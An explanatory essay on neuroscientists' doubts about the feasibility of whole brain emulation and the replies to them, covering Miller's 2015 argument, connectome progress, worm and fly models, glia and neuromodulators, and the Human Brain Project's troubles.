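# Neuroscientists' doubts that whole brain emulation is feasible within centuries, and the replies

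## What emulation requires, and Kenneth Miller's case that it is very far off

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of one particular brain, so that it responds as that brain would. Popular writing usually calls the idea mind uploading. Nobody has yet built one, even of a mouse brain. Some scientists expect it within a century or two, while others think it will take much longer or never happen. The doubters argue that a map of the brain's wiring leaves out too much, and that earlier attempts to simulate brains fell far short of what was promised. Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, made the first argument in a New York Times essay in October 2015.

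### The parts of a brain and the steps of an emulation

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's electrical signals. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review article, gives the usual human count of 86 billion, alongside 84 billion other cells, most of them glia, which support neurons and in some cases influence their signalling. But Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that the evidence is consistent with anything from 61 to 99 billion neurons. A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends them out along a fibre called the axon. Synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* estimates that there are about 7,000 for each neuron of the cerebral cortex and 150 trillion (1.5 × 10¹⁴) in total. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are signalling chemicals that change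 how neurons and synapses respond, often over a distance. A connectome is a complete wiring diagram showing which neurons connect to which.

An emulation differs from a brain simulation, which models brain tissue but need not copy any individual and often uses data averaged over many animals. It also differs from a model that only gets the outputs right. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the second difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

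Making an emulation would take four steps: preserve a brain or record it while it is alive, read its structure, work out what each part does, and run the resulting model. Recording alone will probably not be enough for a human brain. The best current methods follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent recording of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. Dead tissue can be read slowly. Researchers fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes.

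The images show shapes and contacts but very little chemistry, so researchers still have to work out how strongly each synapse acts and how it changes with use. Some of this is the same for a given cell type in every brain and has to be learned only once, but they must read the rest from the brain they want to copy. Teams have already run networks approaching human scale on large computer clusters, though with much simplified neurons. Memory and the speed of connections between processors now limit such runs more than computing power does.

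### Miller's premises

The biologist PZ Myers quotes the technical core of Miller's essay in a blog post, *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015). The following summary of Miller's argument draws on that post and on passages that other commentators quote.

1. Emulation is possible in principle. Miller builds models of brain circuits, the kind of model an emulation would need, and sees no reason in principle why it "could not someday, in the very far future, be achieved". He adds that philosophers still debate the point.

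2. Mapping has barely begun. The best result in 2015 was a piece of tissue containing 1,700 synapses, and a human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many.

3. A wiring diagram gives at best an average strength for each connection. The real strength shifts with every signal, over periods from thousandths of a second to tens of seconds, and learning alters it more lastingly over minutes to years. Miller compares a single fixed number to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

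4. Synapses and dendrites are complicated molecular machines that never stop adapting. A synapse contains over 1,000 different proteins, with several copies of each. On the best current theories, Miller writes, it must also keep adjusting how changeable it is, because otherwise old memories would soon vanish or new ones would hardly form. Chemicals from the brainstem and hormones from the body act on top of all this.

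5. No present method preserves enough. The details that future scientists would need are, in the words that Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist considers problem of uploading the human brain* quotes, "quite likely far beyond what any method today could preserve in a dead brain".

Only the mapping premise describes a problem of scale, which better microscopes and more money could eventually solve. If Miller is right about varying synaptic strengths and molecular make-up, even a perfect wiring diagram of a human brain would not be enough to emulate it. The preservation premise also depends on that claim, because today's methods are inadequate only if emulation needs the details they lose.

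Readers have tended to confuse the different things Miller put timescales on. He offered "My wild guess: centuries" for a connectome the size of a human brain, just after saying that nobody had a realistic estimate. He gave no figure for preserving a brain well enough, saying only that it would "almost certainly" take a very long time. The most quoted phrase, "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now", comes from the same sentence and describes the civilisation that might one day have the technology to revive a brain preserved in that way. The phrase is not a forecast, since Miller hedged it with "perhaps", gave a thousandfold range and attached no probability. *The feasibility of mind uploading*, a blog post on the essay, nevertheless treats it as one and calls it "extremely pessimistic". Miller concludes more modestly that bringing a mind back to life will not be an answer to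 death "for the foreseeable future", and he nowhere calls emulation impossible.

### The mapping premise ten years on

The 1,700 synapses of 2015 came from a speck of tissue about 12 micrometres on a side. In April 2025 a consortium called MICrONS published a map of roughly a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, report that their software detected 524 million synapses in it. The growth factor is

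524,000,000 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 308,000.

Taking a round 10¹⁴ synapses for a human brain, the factor still missing is

10¹⁴ ÷ 524,000,000 ≈ 191,000,

or about 286,000 with the higher count of 1.5 × 10¹⁴. In multiplicative terms the field covered about half the distance in nine and a half years. At the same pace, a little under fourfold a year, it would reach a human brain's worth of synapses in about 2034.

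That date deserves no trust, because it comes from drawing a line through two points and assumes enormous growth in imaging capacity alone. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the cubic millimetre. A human brain is about 1.35 million cubic millimetres, so imaging one in ten years at that rate would take around 340,000 such microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). They also estimate that recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per reconstructed neuron, down from $16,500 for the first worm connectome. Even at $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion to reconstruct, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

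The 524 million is also a raw count. In a sample that people checked by hand, 96% of the software's detections were correct, and it found 89% of the synapses. Assigning synapses to the right cells is harder, because the software sometimes fuses two neurons into one. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* reports that the uncorrected map of the same block of tissue contained more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons that seemed to share four or more synapses, and that about 97% of those pairs turned out to be such errors.

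By the time of publication, proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 of the 84,035 neurons, or 1.7%, and not all of those to their full length. An axon takes between 100 and 1,000 edits, and Bae and colleagues report that a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week. At those rates, the rest of the block would take one person at least several hundred years, and a human brain would take hundreds of millions of person-years. Nobody proposes to proofread a human brain that way. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest software cuts key error rates tenfold or more, which brings the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre down to about the cost of imaging it. But Januszewski and Jain (2026) write in *A connectomics milestone* that even a fruit fly's brain still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

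A small block of tissue also differs from a whole brain in that axons run out of it, and software loses them at the edges and in damaged slices. For one carefully proofread neuron in the mouse data, 359 of its 1,412 outgoing synapses landed on fragments that nobody could trace to a cell body. An emulation needs both local and long connections, so whole nervous systems are arguably the better measure of progress, and by that measure it looks much slower. The first nervous system mapped, in 1986, was that of the worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons. The largest mapped today is that of a male fruit fly, which Januszewski and Jain put at more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. That is a 550-fold increase in forty years, and a human brain still has some 520,000 times as many neurons as the fly. The same naive extrapolation now gives a date early in the twenty-second century,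 about 75 years later than the one from synapse counts.

Neither date is a forecast, because new methods could change either trend. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve its details, has imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, though so far at lower resolution. The figures do support a limited revision of Miller's second premise. His figure of one hundred-billionth is badly out of date, and "centuries" looks too long if anything like the recent pace holds. His remark that no one had a realistic estimate is less dated. This growth doesn't weaken his premises about synaptic strength and molecular make-up, because most of the new maps contain little molecular information.

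### The Brain Preservation Foundation's reply

The Brain Preservation Foundation, which assesses methods of preserving brains, published *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* on 27 October 2015, about two weeks after Miller's essay. The foundation cited its president, Kenneth Hayworth, who likens emulating a human brain to a "moon shot project" to which society would have to devote significant resources over decades. It contrasted those decades with Miller's "thousands or even millions of years", which it read as the length of the project. Because Miller was describing a distant civilisation, this contrast overstates the disagreement. A project that takes decades could still start far in the future, and the dispute is about how soon it could begin with a reasonable hope of success.

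The foundation's argument about pace was chiefly that emulation depends on information technologies, which have long improved exponentially and should continue to do so. It added that neuroscience was attracting money on a new scale, from the European Union's Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative in the United States. Faster computers help with tracing neurons and running models, and software has since greatly improved the tracing. Faster computers help less with the step in between, which is inferring function from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues, writing ten years later, call that step an unsolved problem and describe models as severely short of data. The foundation expected validated models of long-term memory storage within a decade, starting with simple animals, a forecast that now looks too early.

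The foundation's reply to Miller on preservation is more direct. It thought two recent techniques, one from Robert McIntyre and the other from Shawn Mikula, were likely to preserve the connectome and all the molecular detail that memory and identity require. McIntyre's method, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, pumps a chemical fixative through the brain's blood vessels and then stores the brain as a glass-like solid at very low temperature. The foundation wrote that the fixative can halt all molecular activity in neurons within minutes after death. It conceded that whether these methods were sufficient was "still an open question". Both men were competing for the foundation's own prize, so its judgement, though expert, is also that of a sponsor hoping for success.

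Still, if the methods do preserve enough, Miller was wrong to suppose that adequate preservation was itself a very long way off, though he could still be right about emulation. A brain stored well today could be kept until emulation is possible, so a person who hopes for revival would care much less whether that takes fifty years or five hundred. The foundation also asked what an emulation is for. Someone content to keep a lifetime's memories, with "species average" parts replacing whatever was lost, needs less from the preserved tissue than someone who wants an exact copy.

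### Marcus, Myers and the argument from past technologies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected to Miller on more general grounds, in a passage that Myers reproduces. He accepted Miller's account of the brain's complexity as reasonable but said that Miller ignored the speed of technological progress. How long something takes, he argued, depends on the ratio of complexity to progress. He noted that two hundred years ago most people thought flying machines more or less impossible, and nobody could have imagined sequencing a genome for a thousand dollars. He saw a very good chance of uploads within a century or two, and "no real argument to the contrary".

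The history is a good reason not to say "never", but Miller had not said that. It is weak support for a date because it includes only technologies that arrived, a point Myers makes by bringing up jet-packs.

Myers agrees with Miller that the brain is hopelessly complicated, but thinks that an argument from complexity alone invites this rebuttal, since people have been very good at solving problems of mere quantity. He adds two difficulties of a different kind. The first is that recording the details of a system doesn't explain how it works. Reading the letters of a genome is now routine, but no amount of further reading will explain how those letters give rise to a cell. The second is that an emulation must reproduce a particular person's brain. Two people's brains are about equally complex and have much the same layout, but they differ in the details that make each person who they are. A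 machine with a brain's complexity but somebody else's details would be no use to the person hoping to survive in it. Myers concludes that one would have to freeze a brain in an instant and capture the position and state of every molecule, which runs up against physical limits.

This last step demands a lot, and a commenter on the post objected that the copy need only resemble the original as closely as a person who wakes in the morning resembles the one who fell asleep. Myers replied that copying errors are unlike overnight changes because they would not be coherent. But he allowed that there might be "a fair bit of slop" in how precisely a brain must be specified. If synapses were placed to within a tenth of a micrometre and the right proteins were in roughly the right places, he said, the result might be approximately the same person, in the state of someone who had barely survived an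 electric shock, a fall and a hammer blow to the head. He doubted that anyone would achieve even that. His concession still matters, because people do regain consciousness after serious injuries with their memories intact. The foundation drew on the same fact when it proposed looking for memory in features of the brain that are "stable to all the chaos and trauma that affects live brains".

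## Whether a wiring diagram is enough: molecular states, glia and neuromodulators

Many neuroscientists share Miller's view that even a perfect wiring diagram would not be enough. Stated exactly, their argument runs:

1. Behaviour and memory depend on things that a wiring diagram omits: the molecular state of synapses (the kinds, numbers, positions and chemical modifications of their molecules), glia, or neuromodulators.
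2. Nobody could infer these from an annotated connectome, which is the wiring diagram plus everything that the images reveal about cell types, synapse sizes and likely strengths.
3. So an emulation must measure them in the individual brain.

Few people dispute that the details a wiring diagram omits matter, but that alone doesn't show that a structural scan is inadequate, because some of those details can be inferred from the images. For example, a synapse's molecules determine whether it excites or inhibits, and no model works without that information. Yet software can now identify the transmitter at fruit fly synapses from electron microscope images, because researchers trained it on neurons whose transmitter they already knew.

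The example depends on the difference between general knowledge about a cell type and individual data from the brain being copied. Some individual data can also be ignored. A person's hormone levels change between breakfast and lunch, so an emulation could start from any normal value. The argument therefore succeeds only for properties that matter, differ lastingly between individuals, and can't be inferred from the images.

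### Hendricks and Hayworth on the worm

Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist at McGill University who studies *C. elegans*, argued in MIT Technology Review in September 2015, about a month before Miller's essay, that a wiring diagram is not enough to simulate a mind. Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics*, a hostile blog post, reprints much of his article. Hendricks wrote that biologists had known the worm's 302 neurons and their connections for thirty years, so if they could roughly simulate any brain, it should be this one. Yet a static model of the network "lacks most of the information necessary to simulate the mind of the worm". A synapse on the map suggests that one neuron may affect another, but gives little information about how. He added that the chemical modifications and states of gene regulation in a person's neurons do not "average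 out in a large nervous system", because memories are made of them.

In *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth called the worm example "incredibly misleading". He argued that the worm is hard to simulate because nobody has measured enough about how its types of neuron and synapse behave, and that decades of side experiments on other worms could supply those measurements. He then asked whether someone with all that knowledge could tell from images of one particular worm whether it had learned to avoid a smell. Hendricks had given no evidence that they couldn't. Hayworth also pointed to the retina, whose synapses researchers know well enough to have simulated it for two decades. He expected a wiring map alone to show whether a given retinal cell responds to light or to darkness at the centre of its field.

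Hendricks replied in the comments that the two of them agreed about most things, including that the worm could in principle be simulated. But he offered a counterexample to the idea that learning must show up in structure. Worms that starve at a certain salt concentration later avoid it, and Ohno and colleagues had found in 2014 that this learning involves a variant of the insulin receptor moving to particular synapses. Hendricks knew of no evidence that these synapses changed shape, though he conceded that, as far as he knew, nobody had checked with an electron microscope. Tomioka, Jang and Iino (2022) report in *DAF-2c signaling promotes taste avoidance after starvation in Caenorhabditis elegans* that starvation training leads to the release of an insulin-like peptide, which acts through the same receptor in a salt-sensing neuron.

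Hendricks's example is the right kind of counterexample. A trained worm and an untrained one have the same cell types, so researchers can't distinguish them using general knowledge of those types, or from images if the receptors move without leaving a visible mark. Later research makes the lack of a visible mark somewhat less likely, because worms that learn to prefer a higher salt concentration at which they have been fed grow new synapses in their salt-sensing circuit in response to insulin signalling. But learning to avoid salt after starvation is a different task, and whether it leaves a visible mark remains an open question.

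Robert McIntyre, whose preservation method the foundation had praised, then pointed out that the two men meant different things by "connectome". Hendricks meant a graph in which each neuron is a featureless dot and each connection a line, while Hayworth meant the annotated connectome, which includes everything one could infer from detailed images with complete general knowledge. For example, if a neuron's shape reveals its type, and other experiments have shown that this type is always excitatory, the images indirectly provide information about its molecules. McIntyre agreed that the bare graph would not be enough even for a worm. He asked Hendricks what detail neither the images nor general knowledge would reveal, but the thread contains no answer. Hendricks had said only that memory traces "are probably diverse and many could be non-structural".

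### What images reveal about a synapse

Hayworth's claim that images reveal synaptic strength has since gained direct support. In 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, measured how strongly one responded when the other fired, and then found the synapses between them with an electron microscope. Strength rose in proportion to the size of the synapse. An image can therefore give a reasonable estimate of average strength, at least for this kind of connection. The experiment doesn't show that an image can reveal how easily learning will change a synapse, one of the properties Miller said a synapse must keep adjusting.

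Evidence about memory supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it. Hayworth (2015), in an article drafted for Skeptic magazine, cites experiments in which researchers genetically tagged only the mouse neurons active while a fear memory formed. Reactivating the tagged cells with light made the mice recall the memory, and a similar method implanted a false one. These results show that particular cells carry a memory, but not whether it is stored in their wiring, their chemistry or both, because the tagged cells kept both.

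Electron microscopy of tagged cells in the mouse hippocampus has revealed a visible trace of learning. In neurons that had been active during fear learning, more of the axon swellings contacted several cells at once. These neurons showed no strong preference for connecting to one another, although a simple theory of memory predicts that they would. Nobody has yet shown that such traces are enough to read out what an animal learned.

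### Measured signals in the worm

Hendricks's claim about simulation became testable once researchers could stimulate the worm's neurons one at a time. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this in 113 worms with neurons engineered to respond to light and glow when active. They measured responses in 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, signals reliably passed between 1,310 of the pairs, or 6%.

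They compared the measurements with a simulation built from the wiring diagram, using synapse counts to set the strengths of connections and gene expression to decide which were inhibitory. Neurons with direct connections were more likely to respond to each other. But the simulation predicted the sizes of responses poorly. Its R², which would be 1 for a perfect match, was below zero, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the connections' strengths, and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, to the measurements improved the match, but it remained poor.

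Neuropeptides explain part of the gap. These small protein-like molecules drift between neurons instead of crossing a synapse, so a wiring diagram doesn't show them. In 18 mutant worms with defective release of such chemicals, the measurements matched the anatomy somewhat better. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons, about 4% of the 1,310, that communicated in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. They regard this as a lower bound.

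A later model from the same Princeton laboratory predicted much more from the wiring. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes this simple model, in which one neuron can directly influence another only where a synapse exists, with the strengths fitted to the 2023 recordings. On worms not used in the fitting, its predictions reached 92% of the accuracy that the reproducibility of the responses allowed. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections beyond the real ones didn't help. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, nevertheless told The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that for any individual connection wireless signalling "may be very important", and that differences between animals could hide some of its effect.

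Hendricks was right that the anatomy alone was not enough, since the model needed connection strengths estimated from activity. But the researchers estimated them in some worms and used them to predict activity in others, which is what Hayworth means by general knowledge. The 92% measures only how well the model predicts what genetically identical worms have in common. Differences between the worms, including anything one has learned and another hasn't, count as noise, but an emulation would have to get them right.

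### Neuromodulators

The best-known example of fixed wiring producing varied behavior is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. Over several decades, Eve Marder and others have shown that different neuromodulators make this circuit produce different rhythms without changing its wiring. Flavell and Gordus (2022), in *Dynamic functional connectivity in the static connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, review similar findings in the worm, whose anatomy varies little between animals although the coupling between its neurons is very flexible. Hendricks made the same point in a passage quoted by Business Insider, writing that the same connections "can function very differently" depending on the mix of chemical signals present.

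Much of the information a model needs here is general, because cell type largely determines which neuromodulators a cell releases and which receptors it carries. Researchers have already mapped the worm's possible neuropeptide links. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* describes one way to narrow such maps, by keeping only links between neurons that electron microscopy shows to be close together. As its title indicates, though, closely related worms with matching neurons can differ in their signalling. Findings from mice may therefore not carry over to people, and much of the information would have to come from human tissue.

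The level of a neuromodulator at a given moment differs from person to person, but an emulation could reset it. *Organization of neuropeptide systems in the human brain* describes effects that are slower and last longer than ordinary synaptic signals, so a reset brain might take a while to settle, though this would be much less serious than losing a memory.

Marder's laboratory also found that the same identified neuron can differ two- to fourfold between crabs in how much it makes of particular ion channels, the proteins that carry its electrical currents. The animals still produce similar rhythms because the differences compensate for one another. A model that gave every channel its average value could fail, so measuring a cell type once is not always enough. An emulator might instead search for any combination of values that produces normal behaviour, but the copy could then respond differently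 from the original under unusual conditions.

### Glia

Two experiments published in 2025 show why a model can't simply leave out astrocytes, the star-shaped glia that surround many synapses. Katheryn Lefton, Thomas Papouin and colleagues studied how noradrenaline, a neuromodulator linked to alertness, weakens synapses in slices of mouse brain. The effect persisted when they removed the relevant receptors from neurons but disappeared when they removed them from astrocytes. Astrocytes respond to noradrenaline by releasing ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cell, and the adenosine weakens the synapses. Alex Chen, Misha Ahrens and colleagues found a similar pathway in young zebrafish, where it makes the fish stop swimming after their attempts have failed to move them forward.

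A simulation containing only neurons would get both of these wrong. But releasing ATP in response to noradrenaline looks like a general property of astrocytes, and electron microscope images already show the cells' shapes and contacts. Astrocytes would pose a deeper problem only if they also stored individual memories in a form the images don't show. A 2024 study by Michael Williamson, Benjamin Deneen and colleagues raises that possibility. They reported that reactivating the particular astrocytes that had been active while a mouse learned to fear a place could bring the fear back, but they didn't establish whether such cells look different in an electron microscope.

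### Fly models built from wiring

The strongest results in favour of wiring come from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's central brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs into a total that leaks away over time, and fires if that total crosses a threshold. The model leaves out almost everything else, including the shapes of the cells. Even so, simulating sugar on the taste neurons activated the neurons that extend the mouthparts to feed, and the model also recovered a grooming circuit. *Connectomes*, a review article, notes that experimenters confirmed predictions by silencing and activating neurons in living flies.

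This shows that wiring and transmitter types carry a lot of information about inborn behaviour. It provides less evidence about the exact strengths of connections. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, point out that the map shows the paths by which neurons can affect each other but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. It provides the least evidence about memory, because nearly every fly can feed and groom.

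In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest result. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's model, and the activity of a few selected output neurons determines whether a virtual body goes forward, turns, grooms or feeds. Separate controllers, which other researchers had already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The visual activity shown in the video is "somewhat 'decorative'", and plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. A fly without plasticity cannot learn, so the demonstration could not test whether memory depends on molecular details.

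Critics doubted that it tested the wiring either. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty and feed when it touched sugar would have looked much the same. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in the same article that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

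In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) supported the criticism with an experiment. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The body walked very realistically, even though a worm's nervous system doesn't control legs. The Transmitter says Eon used the same kind of training, whereas Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand. Either way, lifelike walking is poor evidence that the brain model is right.

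Hayworth also called Eon's video misleading. He wrote that the field most lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves, and that compiling one would probably take many years and possibly decades. He had told Hendricks in 2015 that side experiments would supply this kind of knowledge, and his estimate for the fly shows that he thinks they involve a lot of work.

### Noise and the necessary level of detail

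In its reply to Miller, the Brain Preservation Foundation made the more general argument that the brain is unlikely to rely on details at the scale of individual molecules, because it is noisy and has many redundant parts.

Suppose that a synapse has N copies of a protein, and that each independently has a probability p of carrying some chemical modification. The number modified will average Np, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). For 100 copies and a probability of one half, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. A synapse that works reliably despite this variation can't depend on which 50 molecules are modified, so an emulation can ignore that detail. But if learning had raised the average to 80, the change would be six standard deviations, and an emulation that assumed 50 would get that synapse wrong. Because of noise, then, an emulation doesn't need to capture the exact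 state of every molecule, as Myers thought it would have to, but it may still need the average molecular composition.

The foundation's argument is stronger for rare proteins. With only five copies, the same calculation gives 2.5 ± 1.1, and a count that varies this much stores information poorly unless the molecules hold one another in place. Redundancy helps too, because small random errors at thousands of synapses tend to cancel out. Hayworth similarly said that a trained artificial network could be copied even from imprecise readings of its connection strengths. But errors cancel only if they are independent. If a memory consists of the same invisible change at a thousand synapses, an emulation that misses the change will miss it at all of them.

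The foundation accepted that researchers would need experiments to find out how much detail is needed. It cited a proposal by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice for an "imitation game", in which a simulation passes if it gives the same responses as real tissue.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote research on emulation, bases his whole approach on this kind of test. In his papers he treats emulation as system identification, an engineering term for working out a model of something from its inputs and outputs. A whole brain is far too complicated to model this way all at once, so he proposes dividing it into components small enough that researchers can record their inputs and outputs. They would fit a model to each component and join the models. If the result didn't behave like the original, they would divide the brain more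 finely or add the missing process.

One attraction of the method is that a fitted model can include the effects of molecules without representing them. If modified receptors make a neuron respond more strongly, the stronger response will appear in the recordings and the model will reproduce it, whatever the cause. But the components must be small, because many mechanisms can produce the same output from a large system, as the walking worm-fly shows. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* therefore says that an emulation's neurons should fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and asks whether an upload carries "the specific memories or synaptic weights of an individual".

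A preserved brain produces no activity to record, so researchers would have to fit their models to recordings from other, living tissue. They would then use images of the preserved brain to choose the right model for each part of it. That would work only if the images revealed every individual difference that mattered, which Hendricks doubted.

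## What the Human Brain Project's critics said, and what its outcome shows

The Human Brain Project, the largest attempt to simulate a human brain, failed, which is another reason to doubt forecasts of emulation. It grew out of the Blue Brain Project, which neuroscientist Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne started with IBM in 2005 to model a small column of rat cortex on a supercomputer. In a July 2009 talk, *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram said of building a human brain, "We can do it within 10 years". He added that if it worked, he would send a hologram to address the same conference in 2019.

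Markram thought the remaining obstacle was mostly computing power. He told the audience that a handful of equations would describe the activity of the cortex, and that each neuron needed about as much computing power as one laptop could supply. His column had some 10,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 8.6 million times as many. He said that no neuron in his brain was the same as any in a listener's, but that all members of a species share the same pattern of circuitry. He had been building this shared pattern rather than copying an individual's brain, so even complete success would have produced a brain simulation rather than an emulation.

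In January 2013 the European Commission chose the idea as one of two "flagships", ten-year research programmes with budgets of about €1 billion each, and the Human Brain Project began that October under Markram's direction. Its written proposal was vaguer than his talk. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) quote its aim as building shared computing infrastructure and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review for the Commission. But Markram was still promising a cell-level simulation of the human brain within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a retrospective first published in Nature.

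Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, described in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* how such promises grow. Someone in a meeting asks for a more exciting text, the scientists promise more, and soon everyone is repeating the promise. A date set this way is weak evidence about neuroscience, so missing it is also weak evidence against more careful forecasts.

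### The revolt of 2014

In spring 2014 the project's three-member executive committee decided to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of functions such as memory and thought, from the next phase, along with 18 laboratories. On 7 July, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014), 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission a letter of protest. More than 800 scientists eventually signed it. In the letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), they wrote that the project's approach was too narrow and its leadership too inflexible and closed, but did not claim that simulating a brain was impossible. They demanded a transparent review, and pledged that without one they would not apply to join the outside "partnering projects" that the organisers expected to supply about half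 the budget.

The complaint about management was the easiest to check, and it proved correct. The project's board began mediation in September 2014, and a committee of 27 scientists reported in March 2015. All but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. According to Scientific American, they found that Markram and two others controlled the board that divided the money among 112 institutions, and that several board members' own projects had benefited from its decisions. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards and reported to them.

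The committee was not wholly independent of the critics, since one member, Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, had signed the letter. But the Commission's own reviewers also called for changes in governance that month. The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* quotes their advice "to avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations". The board had already voted in February to replace the executive committee with a larger body, which ended Markram's control.

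The project may have failed because it was badly managed, which has little to do with whether anyone can simulate a brain. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence that the task was too hard.

### Missing data and the rat cortex of 2015

Dayan's scientific objection, quoted in The Guardian's *Scientists threaten to boycott €1.2bn Human Brain Project*, was that the goal of simulating the brain was "radically premature". Grant's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project* quotes him as saying that it was "crazy" to think researchers knew enough about the brain to know what to simulate. Frégnac and Laurent (2014) wrote in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, a commentary in Nature, that neuroscience lacked a detailed map of the connections within and between brain areas, and that without one there was little to guide a simulation.

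The project's planners held nearly the opposite view. Drawing on its planning documents, Haueis and Slaby report in *Brain in the Shell* that the planners believed earlier research had already produced most of the necessary data, and that models would predict much of what was missing.

In October 2015, six years into Markram's ten-year timeline, there was a partial test. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described the Blue Brain Project's model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from two-week-old rats. The model contained about 31,000 neurons, roughly three times as many as the 2009 column, and 37 million synapses.

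The team inferred those synapses rather than mapping them. They had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain, traced the shapes of 1,009 of them, and sorted the cells into 55 types by shape. They filled the volume with copies of the traced cells, varied slightly at random, at the densities measured for each layer. For a few rare types they had never traced, they used the same type from a neighbouring layer, and they left out two others because the stains were too poor. They treated each place where the branches of two cells overlapped as a possible synapse, and kept only as many as matched known figures for how densely synapses sit along an axon and how many usually link a connected pair.

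The result was a composite of many animals. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* describes versions that each took their layer heights and cell densities from one of five rats, and another version that used averages. But both measurements are coarse, and even the single-rat versions did not contain any rat's actual wiring.

Still, without adjusting the model's settings to fit each case, the team reproduced a range of earlier experiments on brain slices and live animals, including results they had not used to build it. They also found that the simulated tissue could switch sharply between synchronised and unsynchronised firing. So sparse data were enough to imitate some typical behaviour of a small piece of cortex, which counts against the strongest reading of Dayan's remark.

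Later versions of the model showed the method's limits. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* describes one with 4.2 million neurons. Its builders found that the shapes and positions of cells correctly predicted the targets of one major class of inhibitory neuron but did not account for the targeting of two others. The lack of long-range connections was a bigger problem. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* used a block of 211,712 neurons from the newer model, which still lacked most of their synapses because these come from regions outside the block. The researchers replaced the missing input with random noise injected into every cell. A whole-brain model could not treat signals from other regions as noise, so the critics' point about missing connection maps still applies to the project's actual goal.

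### What a simulation would explain

Frégnac and Laurent also complained that nobody had formulated any biological hypotheses for the simulations to test. They considered building a huge database to feed simulations, with no experiments to correct them, "at best, a waste of time and money". Matteo Carandini, a neuroscientist who had signed the open letter, thought that putting every subcellular detail into a simulation of a vast circuit was unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes, even if the simulation worked (quoted in Mineault, 2026, *The Future of the Brain, past and present*).

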